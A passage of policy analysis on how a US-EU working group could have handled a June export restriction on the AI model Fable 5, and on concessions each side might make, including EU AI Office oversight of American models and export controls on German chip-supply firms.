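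A working group might not have prevented the June order, but it could have improved how the order was handled. American officials could have told their European counterparts what they had learned about Fable 5 and found out which hospitals and network operators depended on it. The Europeans could have offered to verify those users. The Commerce Department would have to discuss a restriction with foreign officials before imposing it, and accept that one of them might leak the news to the market or the press, but neither side would have to share how it collects intelligence.

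The EU would have to make concessions too. It has refused to negotiate over its legislation, but Washington will probably want to discuss how the AI Office uses its power to examine American models. The United States would also expect help in keeping advanced technology from China. CERRE describes earlier American pressure for controls on the German companies Zeiss, Trumpf and BASF, which supply parts or chemicals for chipmaking. Those firms would lose sales in China so that other Europeans could have more reliable access to American models, and their governments would have to persuade them that the exchange was worthwhile.
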